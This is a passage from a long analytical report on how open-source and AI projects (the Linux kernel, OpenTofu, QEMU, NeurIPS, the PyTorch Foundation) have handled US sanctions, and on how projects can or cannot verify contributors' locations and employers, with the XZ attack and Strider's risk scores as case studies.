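| Sergey Shtylyov | Open Mobile Platform | Shows a Russian employer, but not whether it was sanctioned |
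| Vladimir Georgiev | Metrotek | Shows a Russian employer, but not whether it was sanctioned |
| Sergey Kozlov, Abylay Ospan | NetUP | Shows a Russian company, which Ospan seems to have left |
| Ivan Kokshaysky | Moscow State University | Shows a university, but not whether it was sanctioned |
| Alexander Shiyan, Dmitry Kozlov, Evgeniy Dushistov | mail.ru | None, because anyone can open an account |
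| Nikita Travkin | A personal website | None |

The evidence is good for Rokosov and fairly good for Semin, but there is none for the four people with mail.ru or personal addresses. A commenter on kirr's post compared mail.ru to GMX, a popular German email service whose users don't work for it.

The Linux Foundation may have had information beyond the addresses. Ryabitsev told tusooa, a critic on social media, that the people removed "were identified as employed by companies on the US and EU sanctions list" and that these companies served the Russian military. Another participant disputed this, claiming that some of the work was on internet television, smart speakers and university research. The foundation doesn't appear to have published a list matching the eleven to sanctioned employers, so outsiders can't settle the disagreement.

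It would be quite a coincidence for every .ru address to fail an individual check of the person's employer. More likely, Kroah-Hartman or the lawyers started from the addresses and left people to prove that they didn't belong on the list. Nikita Shubin, a Russian developer whose address doesn't end in .ru, kept his entries in the file, so this was not a nationality rule either. An address rule is even less accurate than a location rule, because people keep their old addresses when they move or change jobs.

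### Was the removal legally necessary?

The legal case for removing an SDN's employee is stronger when the employee is a maintainer than when they are an occasional contributor. The Linux Foundation's later guidance warns against working on code together with an SDN's developer, and a maintainer's job is mostly working with others. If an American engineer changes a driver, its maintainer will ask questions and request revisions, and the engineer will respond. Ryabitsev, who said he was not a lawyer, thought the large American companies working on the kernel were more exposed than the foundation, because their changes to code that an SDN's employee maintained might count as work for the SDN's benefit.

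Shtylyov's job shows how indirect that benefit can be. He reviewed drivers for chips made by Renesas, a Japanese company. In a discussion Uytterhoeven started about those drivers, Shtylyov wrote that his employer had no interest in them and had only wanted to hire an established maintainer or reviewer. Even if the employer was an SDN, it is hard to see what it would gain from an American's fix to a Renesas network driver. But OFAC defines a service broadly and liability is strict, so a cautious lawyer might still have advised removing him.

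Writing for the Software Freedom Conservancy, a non-profit that supports open-source projects, Sanders (2024) argues in *Linux banned Russian contributors* that the kernel's action was defensible but unnecessary. Many people had assumed that the cause was the American ban on IT services to Russia, which had taken effect a month earlier. Sanders points out that this ban covers services that Americans provide to people in Russia, not patches that Russians send to American projects. He concludes that none of the sanctions on Russia prevents Russians from contributing to American projects under the GPL, the kernel's licence.

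He is right about the patch itself, but the argument is less convincing for maintainers, because an American who helps a maintainer solve a problem may be providing a prohibited service to that maintainer. The post's title is also inaccurate, since the kernel didn't ban Russian contributors.

### What the removed developers objected to

Most of the criticism was about how the maintainers were removed. Kexy Biscuit complained that nobody had reviewed the patch on the mailing list, not even the maintainers it removed. Shubin (2024) objected that Kroah-Hartman had not moved the maintainers' names to the kernel's CREDITS file, which acknowledges past contributors.

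Semin's *Official statement regarding recent Greg' commit 6e90b675cf942e from Serge Semin* reports that a senior maintainer, whom he doesn't name, would not tell him which requirement applied when he asked. Semin summarised the replies as "sanctions", "sorry", "nothing I can do" and a suggestion that he talk to his company's lawyer. He had no such lawyer, because his kernel work had been voluntary for more than a year. He might have had a case under the rule that Bottomley posted, although it is unclear from his statement whether he still worked for Baikal. He wrote that the affair had ended his motivation to volunteer.

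Uytterhoeven writes in *Public statement from LF Legal etc.?* (2024), a comment posted that December, that the rationale had apparently been on the agenda of an invitation-only maintainers' summit in September, a month before the patch. Lack of time therefore doesn't explain the silence. He was still waiting for a public statement from the foundation's lawyers, a written kernel procedure, and an apology to anyone removed by mistake.

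Kroah-Hartman pointed him to the foundation's new sanctions guidance in January 2025. The guidance answers the first request in general terms, but it doesn't explain how the kernel project removes a maintainer or how that person can appeal. No kernel document on the subject seems to have appeared since. In October 2025, Michael Shigorin reopened the mailing-list thread to ask how the removals fitted the kernel's code of conduct.

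### Who returned, and who took over the drivers

At least one of the eleven came back quickly. Abylay Ospan submitted a patch on 23 October that restored him as maintainer of six television drivers, and Kroah-Hartman accepted it in time for a test version of the kernel in early November. Ospan (2024) replaced his old NetUP email address with an Amazon one. He probably already worked for Amazon when he was removed, and asking him would have avoided the mistake. Sergey Kozlov had been listed as a maintainer of five of the same drivers, but Ospan's patch didn't restore him.

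The entries for the three Renesas drivers that Shtylyov reviewed took longer to restore. They had also listed the mailing lists to which developers should send changes, so after Kroah-Hartman deleted them, people began to leave those lists out. Uytterhoeven asked for volunteers to maintain the drivers. His revised patch gave one network driver to Paul Barker and Niklas Söderlund, another to Söderlund alone, and the storage driver to Uytterhoeven himself. On 12 November, more than three weeks after the deletion, Uytterhoeven (2024) sent the restored entries to be merged. Shtylyov had written that he was still interested "but looks like I'm not allowed to anymore". He had also asked the new maintainers whether he could rejoin as a reviewer once the situation was clearer, and Barker had no objection.

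Nobody replaced Semin as the main developer of Baikal support, and in 2026 kernel developers began deleting the code. They removed it from two components in Linux 7.0 and from the storage and PCIe drivers in 7.1, according to www1.ru's *Linux Kernel Stripped of Support for Russian Baikal Processors* (2026). Andy Shevchenko (2026), an Intel engineer who wrote several of the patches, said the code was being removed because the Baikal platform was "not going to be finalized". Manivannan Sadhasivam, a maintainer, asked whether there was "more to the story".

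Baikal chips are losing their place in the kernel partly for commercial reasons. It's FOSS's *Russian Baikal CPUs Are Losing Their Place in the Linux Kernel* notes that the company lost access to its Taiwanese manufacturer in 2022, filed for bankruptcy in 2023, and makes chips that are rare even in Russia. But the kernel's maintainers had also refused Baikal's networking patches and then removed the person who knew its code best, so it isn't surprising that nobody finished the work. Russian developers can maintain support themselves. For example, Daniil Gnusarev (2026) posted 35 patches in February that add support for another Baikal chip to ALT Linux, a Russian Linux distribution.

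### OpenTofu blocked users and removed cloud companies

OpenTofu, another Linux Foundation project, is a tool for setting up cloud servers. It relies on a registry of add-ons called providers, each of which lets it work with a particular cloud company.

Artyushenko (2024), in *yandex cloud is under sanctions?*, describes OpenTofu's pull request 817, from August 2024, as removing support for Yandex Cloud, a Russian company. Some other accounts describe it as a general block on Russian addresses and contributors, but the block on addresses seems to have been a separate measure. Maksim Pinigin, a Russian user, reported that the registry stopped accepting connections from Russia on 27 August and that some Russian providers disappeared. Neither Artyushenko nor Pinigin mentions a ban on Russian contributors.

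prog.world's *The OpenTofu project has published a policy* (2024) dates the decision to a steering committee meeting on 20 August and lists VK Cloud and Cloud.ru among the other companies removed. The committee published its registry policy only in October, after two months without a detailed explanation, and did not restore the providers.

The address block restricted users by location. It would have stopped an American in Moscow from using the registry but not a Yandex engineer in Berlin. The ban on IT services fits this case better than it fits the kernel's, because OpenTofu provides the registry to people in Russia as an online service. But the part of the ban that covers cloud-based services applies only to certain business, design and manufacturing software, which doesn't obviously include a tool for configuring servers.

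Artyushenko noted that FreeBSD, an open-source operating system, had a download mirror at Yandex, and asked whether the project should follow OpenTofu's example. A community member replied that the US-based FreeBSD Foundation didn't govern the project, and the request was closed as "Not A Bug". That answer may reassure contributors in other countries, but sanctions still apply to American contributors.

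### QEMU named the employers

In March 2025, QEMU, a program that simulates one computer on another, faced almost the same problem as the kernel. Alex Bennée (2025) proposed a patch removing two maintainers from QEMU's MAINTAINERS file. He named their organisations, the technology company Yadro and the research institute ISPRAS, and linked to the OFAC entry for each, which let readers check the basis for the decision.

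Three other developers approved the patch before it was merged. Bennée marked one component as orphaned, so users would know it needed a maintainer, and volunteered as a second reviewer for the other. He didn't mention anyone's nationality or cite an email address as evidence. The patch doesn't show whether he warned the two maintainers privately.

When QEMU's developers tidied the same file a year later, they wrote to people first, even though they had more to contact than the kernel's eleven. Peter Maydell (2026) found 50 addresses that hadn't posted to the project's mailing list for at least three years and emailed each person to ask whether they wanted to stay listed. About half replied, some asking to remain and others agreeing to be removed.

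### What an AI project could do differently

If OFAC added a Chinese chip company to the SDN list and one of the company's engineers were a vLLM committer, the project's rules wouldn't cover the situation. Its American members couldn't safely carry on as usual while they decided what to do.

They could suspend the engineer's right to merge code that day and immediately write to explain which listing was the reason and ask whether the employment details were still correct. Asking would have revealed Ospan's move to Amazon. If the details were right, they could publish the change with the employer's name and a link to the listing, as Bennée did. Naming the employer takes away some of the engineer's privacy, but people may suspect something worse if the removal is unexplained.

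The project should also find someone to maintain the engineer's code before deleting anything, because removing entries from a file that assigns reviewers automatically can misdirect patches. The Renesas drivers went without their mailing lists because nobody had checked what else the deleted entries did. On a project as busy as vLLM, three weeks of misdirected patches would be a serious problem.

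Chinese developers were among the first to object to the kernel's removals, though none of the eleven people removed came from a Chinese company. If an AI project with many Chinese contributors removed someone without giving a reason, the others could not tell whether the rule also applied to them.

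## How have AI conferences and foundations treated sanctioned and restricted organisations?

In March 2026, the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS), one of the largest academic AI conferences, announced that it couldn't take papers from institutions under US sanctions. The announcement linked to a government search tool that covers many more organisations than the law required NeurIPS to refuse. Many Chinese AI researchers had to guess whether the rule applied to them. Four days later, NeurIPS apologised and narrowed the rule. The same US laws apply to the PyTorch Foundation, which has given a board seat to Huawei, one of the companies the original NeurIPS rule would have excluded.

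### From the handbook to the apology

NeurIPS depends on volunteers. NeurIPS (2025) counted 21,575 submissions and 21,921 technical reviewers for that year's conference. The foundation that runs it is a Californian non-profit, so it has to follow OFAC's sanctions rules even though this year's main meeting is in Sydney.

The NeurIPS foundation published its 2026 handbook for authors and reviewers on 23 March. *The NeurIPS Sanctions Controversy* (2026), a blog analysis, reproduces the handbook's original clause on sanctions. According to the clause, American law prohibited services such as peer review, editing and publishing for "individuals representing sanctioned institutions", so NeurIPS was "unable to accept or publish submissions from these institutions". The clause linked to OFAC's search tool but didn't define a sanctioned institution.

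On 25 March the China Computer Federation, a professional society, urged Chinese researchers not to submit papers to NeurIPS or review for it. Caixin's *Top AI Conference Tightens Sanctions Compliance, Snaring Chinese Tech Giants* (2026) reports that two researchers at the Chinese company Tencent declined senior positions at the conference. The protest extended beyond China. The Transmitter's *Neuroscience conference policy draws confusion, apology* reports that Tan Zhi Xuan, a computer scientist at the National University of Singapore with no tie to a listed institution, announced on 26 March that they would not review for NeurIPS that year.

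Baptista reported for Reuters that the China Association for Science and Technology (CAST), the country's largest federation for science and technology professionals, stopped funding trips to NeurIPS on Friday 27 March and promised the money to domestic conferences or to foreign ones that respected Chinese academics' rights. Yicai Global (2026) adds that CAST would no longer accept this year's NeurIPS papers as representative work in applications for its own projects. *The NeurIPS Sanctions Controversy* describes a much broader effect on tenure and university rankings, but that effect would depend on universities following CAST's example. The Chinese Association of Automation also asked its members to stay away, according to The Star's *China tech groups call for boycott of top AI conference* (2026).

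NeurIPS apologised later that Friday. In its statement, NeurIPS (2026) blames a miscommunication with its legal team and denies intending to restrict anyone "beyond our mandatory compliance obligations". This explanation is plausible because the conference's earlier policy had excluded only Specially Designated Nationals (SDNs), as Baptista notes, and no change in the law explains a wider ban. But the boycott probably affected the timing, because the correction came four days after the handbook and within hours of CAST's announcement.

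### Which organisations each version covered

The first version of NeurIPS's eligibility policy excluded "sanctioned institutions" and left readers to look up which ones those were. The final version, in *Institutional Eligibility*, excludes Specially Designated Nationals (SDNs) and anyone the conference "reasonably believes represents or is affiliated with an SDN". NeurIPS will consider submissions from people and institutions classed as "Non-SDN".

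The tool that NeurIPS first linked to also covers lists with narrower effects. One of these lists names Chinese military companies, according to OFAC. Communications Daily notes that these companies face only investment restrictions, which don't stop Americans from reviewing their papers.

Press accounts confused the lists. An AI-generated digest that Caixin attached to its article puts Huawei, SenseTime, Megvii, Hikvision and SMIC on the SDN list, but all five are on the investment list. Yicai Global reported that NeurIPS had excluded institutions on the "entity list", which the Commerce Department maintains and OFAC's tool doesn't include. That mistake is easier to understand, since the original clause also mentioned "trade restrictions" without explaining which ones.

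| Organisation | US lists | Version of 23 March | Version of 27 March |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei, SMIC, Hikvision, SenseTime, Megvii, CloudWalk | OFAC's Chinese military-industrial list and the Entity List | Excluded | Accepted |
| Harbin Institute of Technology, Cambricon | Entity List | Unclear | Accepted |
| Skoltech (a Russian research university), Sberbank | SDN list | Excluded | Excluded |

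The middle row shows why university researchers also became alarmed. Searching for the Harbin Institute of Technology in OFAC's tool should have reassured its researchers, but a cautious one could still have taken "trade restrictions" to mean the Entity List and decided not to submit.

### What the final policy still forbids

Most of the public argument was about China, but the final policy may hurt Russian researchers more. Skoltech's staff have published at NeurIPS, and the university has been on the US list of Specially Designated Nationals (SDNs) since August 2022. A doctoral student there can't submit a paper, whatever the student's citizenship, while a Russian at an unlisted university in Berlin can. The policy also affects a few Chinese companies that are SDNs, such as Integrity Technology Group, a Beijing cybersecurity company that OFAC sanctioned in January 2025 over its alleged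 role in hacking.

NeurIPS doesn't define "affiliated", which could be much broader than OFAC's test of 50 percent ownership. Suppose a professor at an unlisted university consults one day a week for Sberbank. The conference could easily find out, because NeurIPS (2026) requires authors to list every affiliation, including part-time consulting, in a public profile on OpenReview, the website that handles submissions. The handbook describes using these profiles to detect conflicts of interest, but not to check for sanctions. NeurIPS doesn't explain whether the professor's consulting would disqualify a paper, or what would happen to five co-authors with no such tie.

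The policy may also be stricter than the law. It treats peer review as a service that Americans can't provide to SDNs, whereas OFAC's 2004 letter to the IEEE allowed a very similar process. *The NeurIPS Sanctions Controversy* also cites a 2024 settlement, *GPE v. OFAC*, in which OFAC accepted that sanctioned people could speak at public conferences under certain conditions, including that no money changed hands. But no court has ruled on whether peer review is a prohibited service, and the foundation would have to pay any penalty.

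Yasser Roudi, an Iranian-born professor at King's College London, suggested to The Transmitter that NeurIPS could tell researchers whether it had asked OFAC for an exemption. The eligibility page doesn't mention an exemption.

NeurIPS defends its policy as consistent with those of the IEEE and the Association for Computing Machinery. Organisers can also face complaints for being too lenient. In 2023 a Ukrainian entrepreneur, Denis Dovgopoliy, objected that a European computational linguistics conference had admitted people from sanctioned Russian companies, according to AIN.UA's *EACL 2023 conference welcomes representatives of sanctioned russian companies* (2023).

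The corrected text wrongly places OFAC in the State Department instead of the Treasury, and the handbook now refers authors to "U.S. State Department Guidelines". The link still leads to the right place, but the mistake suggests that nobody familiar with sanctions checked the wording, even after a dispute caused by citing the wrong list.

### Did researchers stay away?

The boycott changed some researchers' plans. The Wire China's *The AI Science Separation* (2026) reported in April that CAST had kept its measures in place despite the apology. A Chinese scientist who had held a senior reviewing role told the magazine that many colleagues had decided not to submit because they feared a NeurIPS paper would look "politically incorrect" and damage their careers. Another researcher was undecided because his co-authors worked in different regions and had different priorities.

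It is hard to tell whether enough people stayed away from NeurIPS to affect the conference. NeurIPS doesn't appear to have published its 2026 submissions by country, and the total alone could hide a modest Chinese boycott because the conference has been growing so fast. Submissions more than doubled between 2020 and 2025.

The available signs don't suggest that participation in NeurIPS has collapsed. In August, NeurIPS (2026) reported 477 workshop proposals, significantly more than the year before, though it gave no breakdown by country and a workshop needs only a few organisers. The organising committee includes people from Peking University and Ant Group. Liu Tie-Yan is giving an invited talk, the first by someone from a mainland Chinese university or research institute, according to 网易's *NeurIPS 2026 首度跨三洲办会！刘铁岩成国内高校院所特邀演讲第一人* (2026).

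The China Computer Federation downgraded IJCAI, a large international AI conference, in its influential conference ranking. 雷峰网's *IJCAI 2026 复盘局* reports that Chinese researchers submitted no fewer papers as a result and were the largest group of submitters, but that visa problems kept many from attending. A lower ranking is a milder signal than a call for a boycott, but the example is a reason not to assume that researchers do what their professional bodies ask.

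A full boycott would have been serious. The Wire China cites an analysis by AI World, which maps AI research, showing that China overtook the United States in papers presented at NeurIPS in 2025 and that Tsinghua University replaced Google as the top contributor. *The NeurIPS Sanctions Controversy* puts mainland Chinese institutions' share of accepted papers at only 12 to 15 percent, but the blog doesn't explain this estimate, which is hard to reconcile with AI World's analysis. Losing reviewers may have mattered more than losing papers, because a conference can accept fewer papers but can't easily replace thousands of experienced reviewers in a few weeks.

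### Huawei's reviewers at the IEEE

The IEEE had made a similar mistake seven years earlier. In May 2019, shortly after the Commerce Department put Huawei on the Entity List, the association stopped the company's employees from reviewing papers for its journals, though they could still submit their own.

That distinction made some sense, because export law restricts sending unpublished work to a listed company but not receiving papers from one. But the restriction was probably unnecessary, because the export rules treat a manuscript as published when its author submits it to a journal's editors and reviewers for publication.

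The China Computer Federation also protested the IEEE's earlier restriction on Huawei's reviewers. According to *The NeurIPS Sanctions Controversy*, the Commerce Department clarified that peer review was not a controlled service under the export rules. The IEEE let the reviewers return in early June, within days of the restriction becoming public.

In both cases, an American organisation responded to a government list by excluding people it could legally work with, then changed course within days under pressure from Chinese researchers. Both exclusions affected Huawei's employees, though Huawei has never been a Specially Designated National (SDN).

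The IEEE's correction is more secure than NeurIPS's because it rests on an answer from the regulator. NeurIPS changed its policy based on its own reading of the law, and OFAC has not published a similar clarification for it. The foundation could widen the exclusion again if it received more cautious legal advice, even if the sanctions stayed the same.

### Chinese companies in the PyTorch Foundation

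Huawei joined the PyTorch Foundation in 2023 as a Platinum member, the top level. In September 2026 the chip designer Cambricon and Alibaba Cloud joined at the same level, and Ant Group joined one level below, according to The Stack's *PyTorch Foundation adds Chinese tech trio as members*. The foundation announced the new members at its conference in Shanghai, less than nine months after Senator Cotton cited Huawei's and Alibaba's role in open-source software as a security concern.

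Huawei and Cambricon are both on the Entity List. They can still join the foundation because the list restricts exports to them but doesn't cover the code that the foundation's projects publish. Membership fees aren't exports to them either, since the companies pay the foundation. Huawei is also on OFAC's investment list, but that doesn't prevent it from joining because the foundation isn't buying its shares.

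Huawei is not an SDN. If OFAC made it one, the foundation would have to stop accepting its fees and end its membership. The foundation's parent, the Linux Foundation, has therefore been fairly consistent in welcoming Huawei even though another of its projects, the Linux kernel, removed maintainers over suspected ties to Russian SDNs. Other members still have to be careful about sharing unpublished technical details with Huawei and Cambricon in private meetings.

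According to The Linux Foundation's *Alibaba Cloud, Ant Group, Cambricon and Huawei Come Together in Shanghai* (2026), Alibaba Cloud and Cambricon each get one seat on the governing board and one on the Technical Advisory Council. Neither seat includes permission to merge code, which people still have to earn individually, so a company can't use its membership to insert a backdoor into a release.

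Companies gain more influence over the code by paying engineers to write it than by holding board seats. Fred Li, who leads an open-source team at Huawei, credits the company's engineering work with making its Ascend chips the first additional platform in PyTorch. Huawei also helped start the working group on support for different chips. The Linux Foundation counts more than 250 Chinese organisations that contribute to the PyTorch Foundation's projects, and most of them can't have board seats. Removing Huawei from the board would therefore barely reduce its influence on the software, and would change nothing for the people who review its patches.

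### What AI platforms ask of users and contributors

AI projects' written rules, including vLLM's, rarely deal with contributors' ties to sanctioned organisations. Most of these projects instead rely on GitHub, whose trade-control policy bars Specially Designated Nationals (SDNs) from using the site and restricts some services by location.

GitHub's policy distinguishes between public and private code, as export law does. In July 2019 it cut off private repositories for users in Iran, Syria and Crimea but left public ones available. Nat Friedman, then its chief executive, said the restrictions were based on residence and location, not nationality. GitHub restored full service to Iran in January 2021 after OFAC granted it a licence. An Iranian developer could therefore contribute to a public AI project throughout this period, unless the project had its own restrictions.

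Model developers' terms mostly concern users. Meta's licence for Llama 4, released in 2025, requires users to obey trade laws and withholds rights to the multimodal models from individuals living in the European Union and companies based there. This restriction is based on location and affects some of America's closest allies. Meta had blamed uncertainty about European regulation when it announced that it would hold back such models.

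Publishers on Hugging Face can apply their own rules by "gating" a model, which requires people to submit a form before downloading it. The publisher can approve requests automatically or one at a time. Meta's form for Llama asks for name, date of birth, country and affiliation. People can avoid a restriction by entering a false country or employer, and anyone who has downloaded the weights can pass copies to people who never saw the form.

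## Can a project find out who its contributors are and whom they work for?

An open-source project can usually find out where its main contributors live and work, because most of them don't hide it, but it can't reliably find this out about someone who lies. Profiles, email addresses and commit records contain whatever people typed, as do the forms on Hugging Face. Even companies that run background checks have hired people under false identities.

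### Profile locations

GitHub users can give a location on their profile. In *Should Uncle Sam Worry About ‘Foreign’ Open-Source Software?*, Geer, Meyers and colleagues (2022) used this field to estimate where the developers of popular packages live. They started with the 100 most downloaded Python packages and the 70 JavaScript packages that other software most depends on, and analysed the 98 Python and 63 JavaScript packages that linked to GitHub. They used a tool called GitGeo to predict the countries of each package's top 100 contributors, and then of the top ten alone.

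Generally, less than 10 percent of a package's contributors appeared to be in Russia or China. But on some packages more than half gave no location, so the true share could be much higher. About 17 percent of the leading Python contributors and 10 percent of the JavaScript ones had empty profiles, with no company or email address.

Geer and colleagues concluded that location was a "proxy of dubious quality" for security and that buyers should focus on the software's integrity. Meyers had an interest in that advice because he worked for Chainguard, which sells software supply-chain security, but the gaps in the data are real.

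A defence contractor told the researchers that some government networks had banned NGINX, a popular web server, because one of its developers was Russian. The researchers had not heard of any official worrying about packages whose developers gave no information about themselves. An agency that bans the first kind of package but ignores the second penalises developers for being open about where they live.

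Newer measurements have similar gaps. *Art in Humanity's Code* (2026) looked up the main contributors to a large sample of GitHub repositories and found that only 22,349 of 96,581, or 23 percent, gave a location. *pymatgen* (2026), a paper about a Python library for materials science, found that 45 percent of the library's 276 contributors gave no location. After checking a public team page and filling in other gaps by hand, the researchers still couldn't place 24 percent of contributors, but those people had written only 5 percent of the merged pull requests. A project that makes an effort can therefore locate the people who do most of its work. It knows least about occasional contributors, who tend to have the least power.

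The answers also take work to interpret. *Mapping GitHub Sponsorships* (2026) warns about entries such as "Remote" and "Earth". In *Reflection on Code Contributor Demographics and Collaboration Patterns in the Rust Community* (2025), about a third of the automatically assigned countries were inconsistent, and the researchers had to correct them by hand.

People who state their location mostly seem to tell the truth. Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2025), in *Who is using AI to code?*, found that self-reported locations closely matched those from users' IP addresses, which roughly show where a computer connects from. Self-reported locations are therefore useful for estimating a country's share of developers, since a few false entries hardly change the estimate, but less useful for a security check, which has to catch those few.

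IP addresses aren't reliable for that purpose either, because a virtual private network (VPN) can make a user in Moscow appear to be in Amsterdam. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI banned a group of ChatGPT accounts that it linked to a pro-Russian influence operation. OpenAI said the users had used VPNs to get around its restriction on Russia.

### Email addresses and employers

Contributors don't necessarily know one another's employers. *Characterising Open Source Co-opetition in Company-hosted Open Source Software Projects* (Osborne, Ye and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier research in which company developers reported little interest in where other contributors worked. An email address can reveal a contributor's employer if it is a company address, but not if it is a personal Gmail address.

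An email address can also hint at a country. *The Impact of the COVID-19 Pandemic on Women's Contribution to Public Code* (2024) located more than 560,000 authors by the country code at the end of their email addresses, and others by their university's domain. The method is reasonable for broad statistics, but the kernel's removal of everyone with a .ru address shows how badly it can work for individuals. Careless use of it in AI projects would also place many start-up employees in Anguilla, because .ai is that Caribbean island's country code.

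Git, the program that records commits, accepts any name and email address a user types, so an address is easy to forge. A project gets better evidence if it sends a confirmation message to a company address and the contributor replies. A reply shows only that the person can read mail at that company, and doesn't rule out a second employer.

A contributor's employer may lie about where it is based. *Russian Software Company Pretending to Be American* (Schneier, 2022) discusses Pushwoosh, whose code was in about 8,000 smartphone apps. Pushwoosh presented itself as American, based at various times in California, Maryland and Washington, but Reuters found from Russian company filings that its headquarters were in Novosibirsk. Few volunteer maintainers would search foreign company registers before accepting a patch.

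### What time zones revealed about XZ

Git also records the time of each commit and the computer's time zone, as an offset from Coordinated Universal Time (UTC). *Better Analyzing Foreign Adversary Threats to Open-Source Software* (Sherman and Bibaud, 2025) explains that the offset can sometimes identify a region. Someone who switches between UTC+9:30 and UTC+10:30 with the seasons probably lives in South Australia. Most offsets are less informative. UTC+8 covers China, but also Taiwan, the Philippines and part of Russia.

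A VPN doesn't change the recorded offset, so a person who hides their internet address may still reveal their time zone. They can avoid this by changing the computer's clock settings or having software rewrite the records automatically.

Jia Tan, the identity behind the XZ backdoor, left a long record of commits. Colomar (2024), in *Analysis on who is Jia Tan, and who he could work for*, a thread on a security mailing list, counted 676 commits at UTC+8, ten at UTC+3 and four at UTC+2. Sherman and Bibaud point to two commits made 71 minutes apart, the first marked UTC+3 (Eastern Europe) and the second UTC+8 (China). Nobody can travel that far in that time. They conclude that the attacker faked the Chinese time zone, sometimes carelessly, and probably worked somewhere around Eastern Europe or Israel.

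At least some of these jumps have a more innocent explanation. Joey Hess (2024), another developer in the thread, noticed that many of the odd commits name Lasse Collin, XZ's original maintainer, as the person who applied them. They may have picked up Collin's time zone when he did so. Collin is Finnish, and Finland is at UTC+2 in winter and UTC+3 in summer. Colomar, who had suspected that Jia Tan was visiting an intelligence agency on those days, agreed that this could explain some of the jumps. Sherman and Bibaud don't discuss the possibility. If Collin applied the first commit in their example, the jump isn't evidence of faking.

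The attacker's working hours are inconclusive. Jacob Bachmeyer, also writing in the thread, disputed the theory that these hours fitted an office day at UTC+3. He estimated that activity ran from about noon to 17:00 UTC. That would mean a 9 a.m. start at UTC−3, but he thought the few places with that offset were unlikely bases. In China the same hours run from 8 p.m. to 1 a.m., which would suit a volunteer with a day job or someone pretending to be one.

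Securelist, a security research site, notes that the malicious commits of February and March 2024 fell outside the account's usual hours. It suggests that a second person may have used the account, a team may have shared it, or the attacker may have been in a hurry. *Timeline of the xz open source attack* reports that one commit has a different full name, Jia Cheong Tan. Despite this analysis, nobody can say with confidence which continent the attacker was on.

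Honest contributors also produce strange time zones. A developer who commits from a laptop in Berlin and then from a cloud server set to UTC appears to change countries within minutes. Sherman and Bibaud acknowledge that an attacker who kept a separate computer for the false identity and never changed its settings would be harder to detect.

### Checking identity documents

Some open-source communities check identity in person. A developer can sign work with a cryptographic key, which links all of it to whoever holds that key. To connect the key to a name, other developers meet its owner, usually look at an identity document, and add their signatures to the key. Debian requires would-be developers to get such signatures from existing ones, and Linux kernel developers maintain a similar network.

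Signing keys in person makes it harder to invent a contributor, since someone has to turn up. But volunteers aren't trained to recognise forged passports. At a Debian event in 2006, a developer presented a card from the "Transnational Republic", which is not a country, and several others accepted it. A signed key also doesn't show whom its owner works for.

Geer and colleagues favour tools that confirm who built a piece of software, and compare this to the "know your customer" rules that require banks to identify their clients. One tool they mention, gitsign, links a commit to an online account that the developer logs into. This helps show that the commit came from the expected account, but it works equally well for an account in an invented name.

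A verified credential is a digitally signed statement from an organisation that knows the relevant fact. An employer could certify that a contributor works there, and the project could check the signature without seeing a passport or home address. Of these methods, this is the best suited to a rule about employers, and it could have helped some of the removed kernel maintainers show where they worked. A credential is only as reliable as the organisation that issues it. A government that wanted to place an agent could get a friendly company to issue a genuine one. A student or an unemployed volunteer might have no organisation to ask for one.

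Video calls can fail to catch impostors, as North Korea's IT workers have repeatedly shown. Thousands of these workers take remote jobs abroad under false identities, mainly to earn money for their government. In July 2024 the American security-training company KnowBe4 disclosed that it had hired one after four video interviews. The background check found no problems because the worker was using a real American's identity, with an AI-altered photograph. KnowBe4 noticed only when the new employee's laptop started loading malware.

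KnowBe4 could run a background check and monitor the worker's laptop because it was hiring an employee. An open-source project can rarely do either with a volunteer. The worker also claimed to be American, so asking about nationality would have drawn a false answer.

### Accounts that AI agents run

A project learns less from a contributor's identity, even a genuine one, when software does the contributor's work. Axios' *AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software* (2026) describes OpenClaw, an open-source agent that almost anyone can set up to search projects for flaws and submit reports. Christopher Robinson, chief technology officer of the Open Source Security Foundation, estimated that a popular project used to get two or three reports a week. Some now get hundreds at once, and many of the people submitting them can't answer follow-up questions.

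In such a case, a project might know exactly who owns the account and where they work, but not who, if anyone, understands the submission. Agents also make false identities easier to create. The people the XZ attacker apparently invented had little history, but someone with a team of agents could give each invented person months of useful bug fixes, in a consistent time zone and at believable hours. A long record of good work would then be weaker evidence that a real, committed volunteer was behind the account.

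### Strider's risk scores

Several companies sell tools that trace contributors' connections. One of them, Strider, published *Lying in wait* in August 2025 to present its tool. The report examines openvino-genai, software for running generative AI models on ordinary computers. The project has just over 100 contributors, and Strider gave more than 21 percent of them a non-zero risk score. These scores range from one to four, depending on a person's connections to organisations that Strider considers high-risk. Strider doesn't disclose how many people received each score.

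Strider's report describes two contributors with the top score, both of whom reviewed other people's changes. All the reasons it gives concern their past work and education. One had worked for two Russian companies that are now under US sanctions, and the other had worked for a third. Both had degrees from a university in Nizhny Novgorod that does research for Russia's defence ministry. Strider doesn't say when they held those jobs or where they worked when it flagged them. OFAC's restrictions on a company don't extend to people who have left it, so the report doesn't show that an American project had to exclude either contributor. It also doesn't present any malicious code from them.

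The university connection may have an ordinary explanation. Intel develops openvino-genai, and its largest Russian office was in Nizhny Novgorod until it sold the site, according to Leave Russia, which tracks companies' withdrawals from the country. An Intel project could easily attract graduates of a local university. This doesn't establish where the two contributors worked, but a score based on education could flag people simply because they studied near a large employer.

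Strider's other example is the owner of treelib, a Python package with about 878,000 downloads a month, who has worked at Alibaba Cloud since 2022. China's government punished Alibaba Cloud for not promptly reporting the Log4j flaw, so a cautious user might reasonably want to know about the owner's job. But Strider also cites the owner's doctorate from a university with military research ties, and again shows nothing wrong with the code.

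Outsiders can't easily check the scores. Route Fifty's *Foreign adversaries are trying to weaponize open-source software, report finds* notes that Strider did not specify how it connected the people it described to their jobs. Matching a username to a CV is error-prone, especially when the name is common.

Other accounts described the findings in stronger terms. Strider's press release, *Lying in Wait* (2025), recast the non-zero scores as affiliations that "present nation-state security threats". Politico began its story by saying that government-affiliated hackers were "directly contributing code" to popular software. Strider benefits from this alarm because it advertises the screening tool in its report.

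The report describes real attacks by states, but few of them are evidence for screening contributors. Of the five incidents in its introduction, only XZ involved a contributor who had gained a project's trust. In one of the others, attackers uploaded their own malicious packages to PyPI, and in another they exploited the flaw in Log4j.

### easyjson and fast-glob

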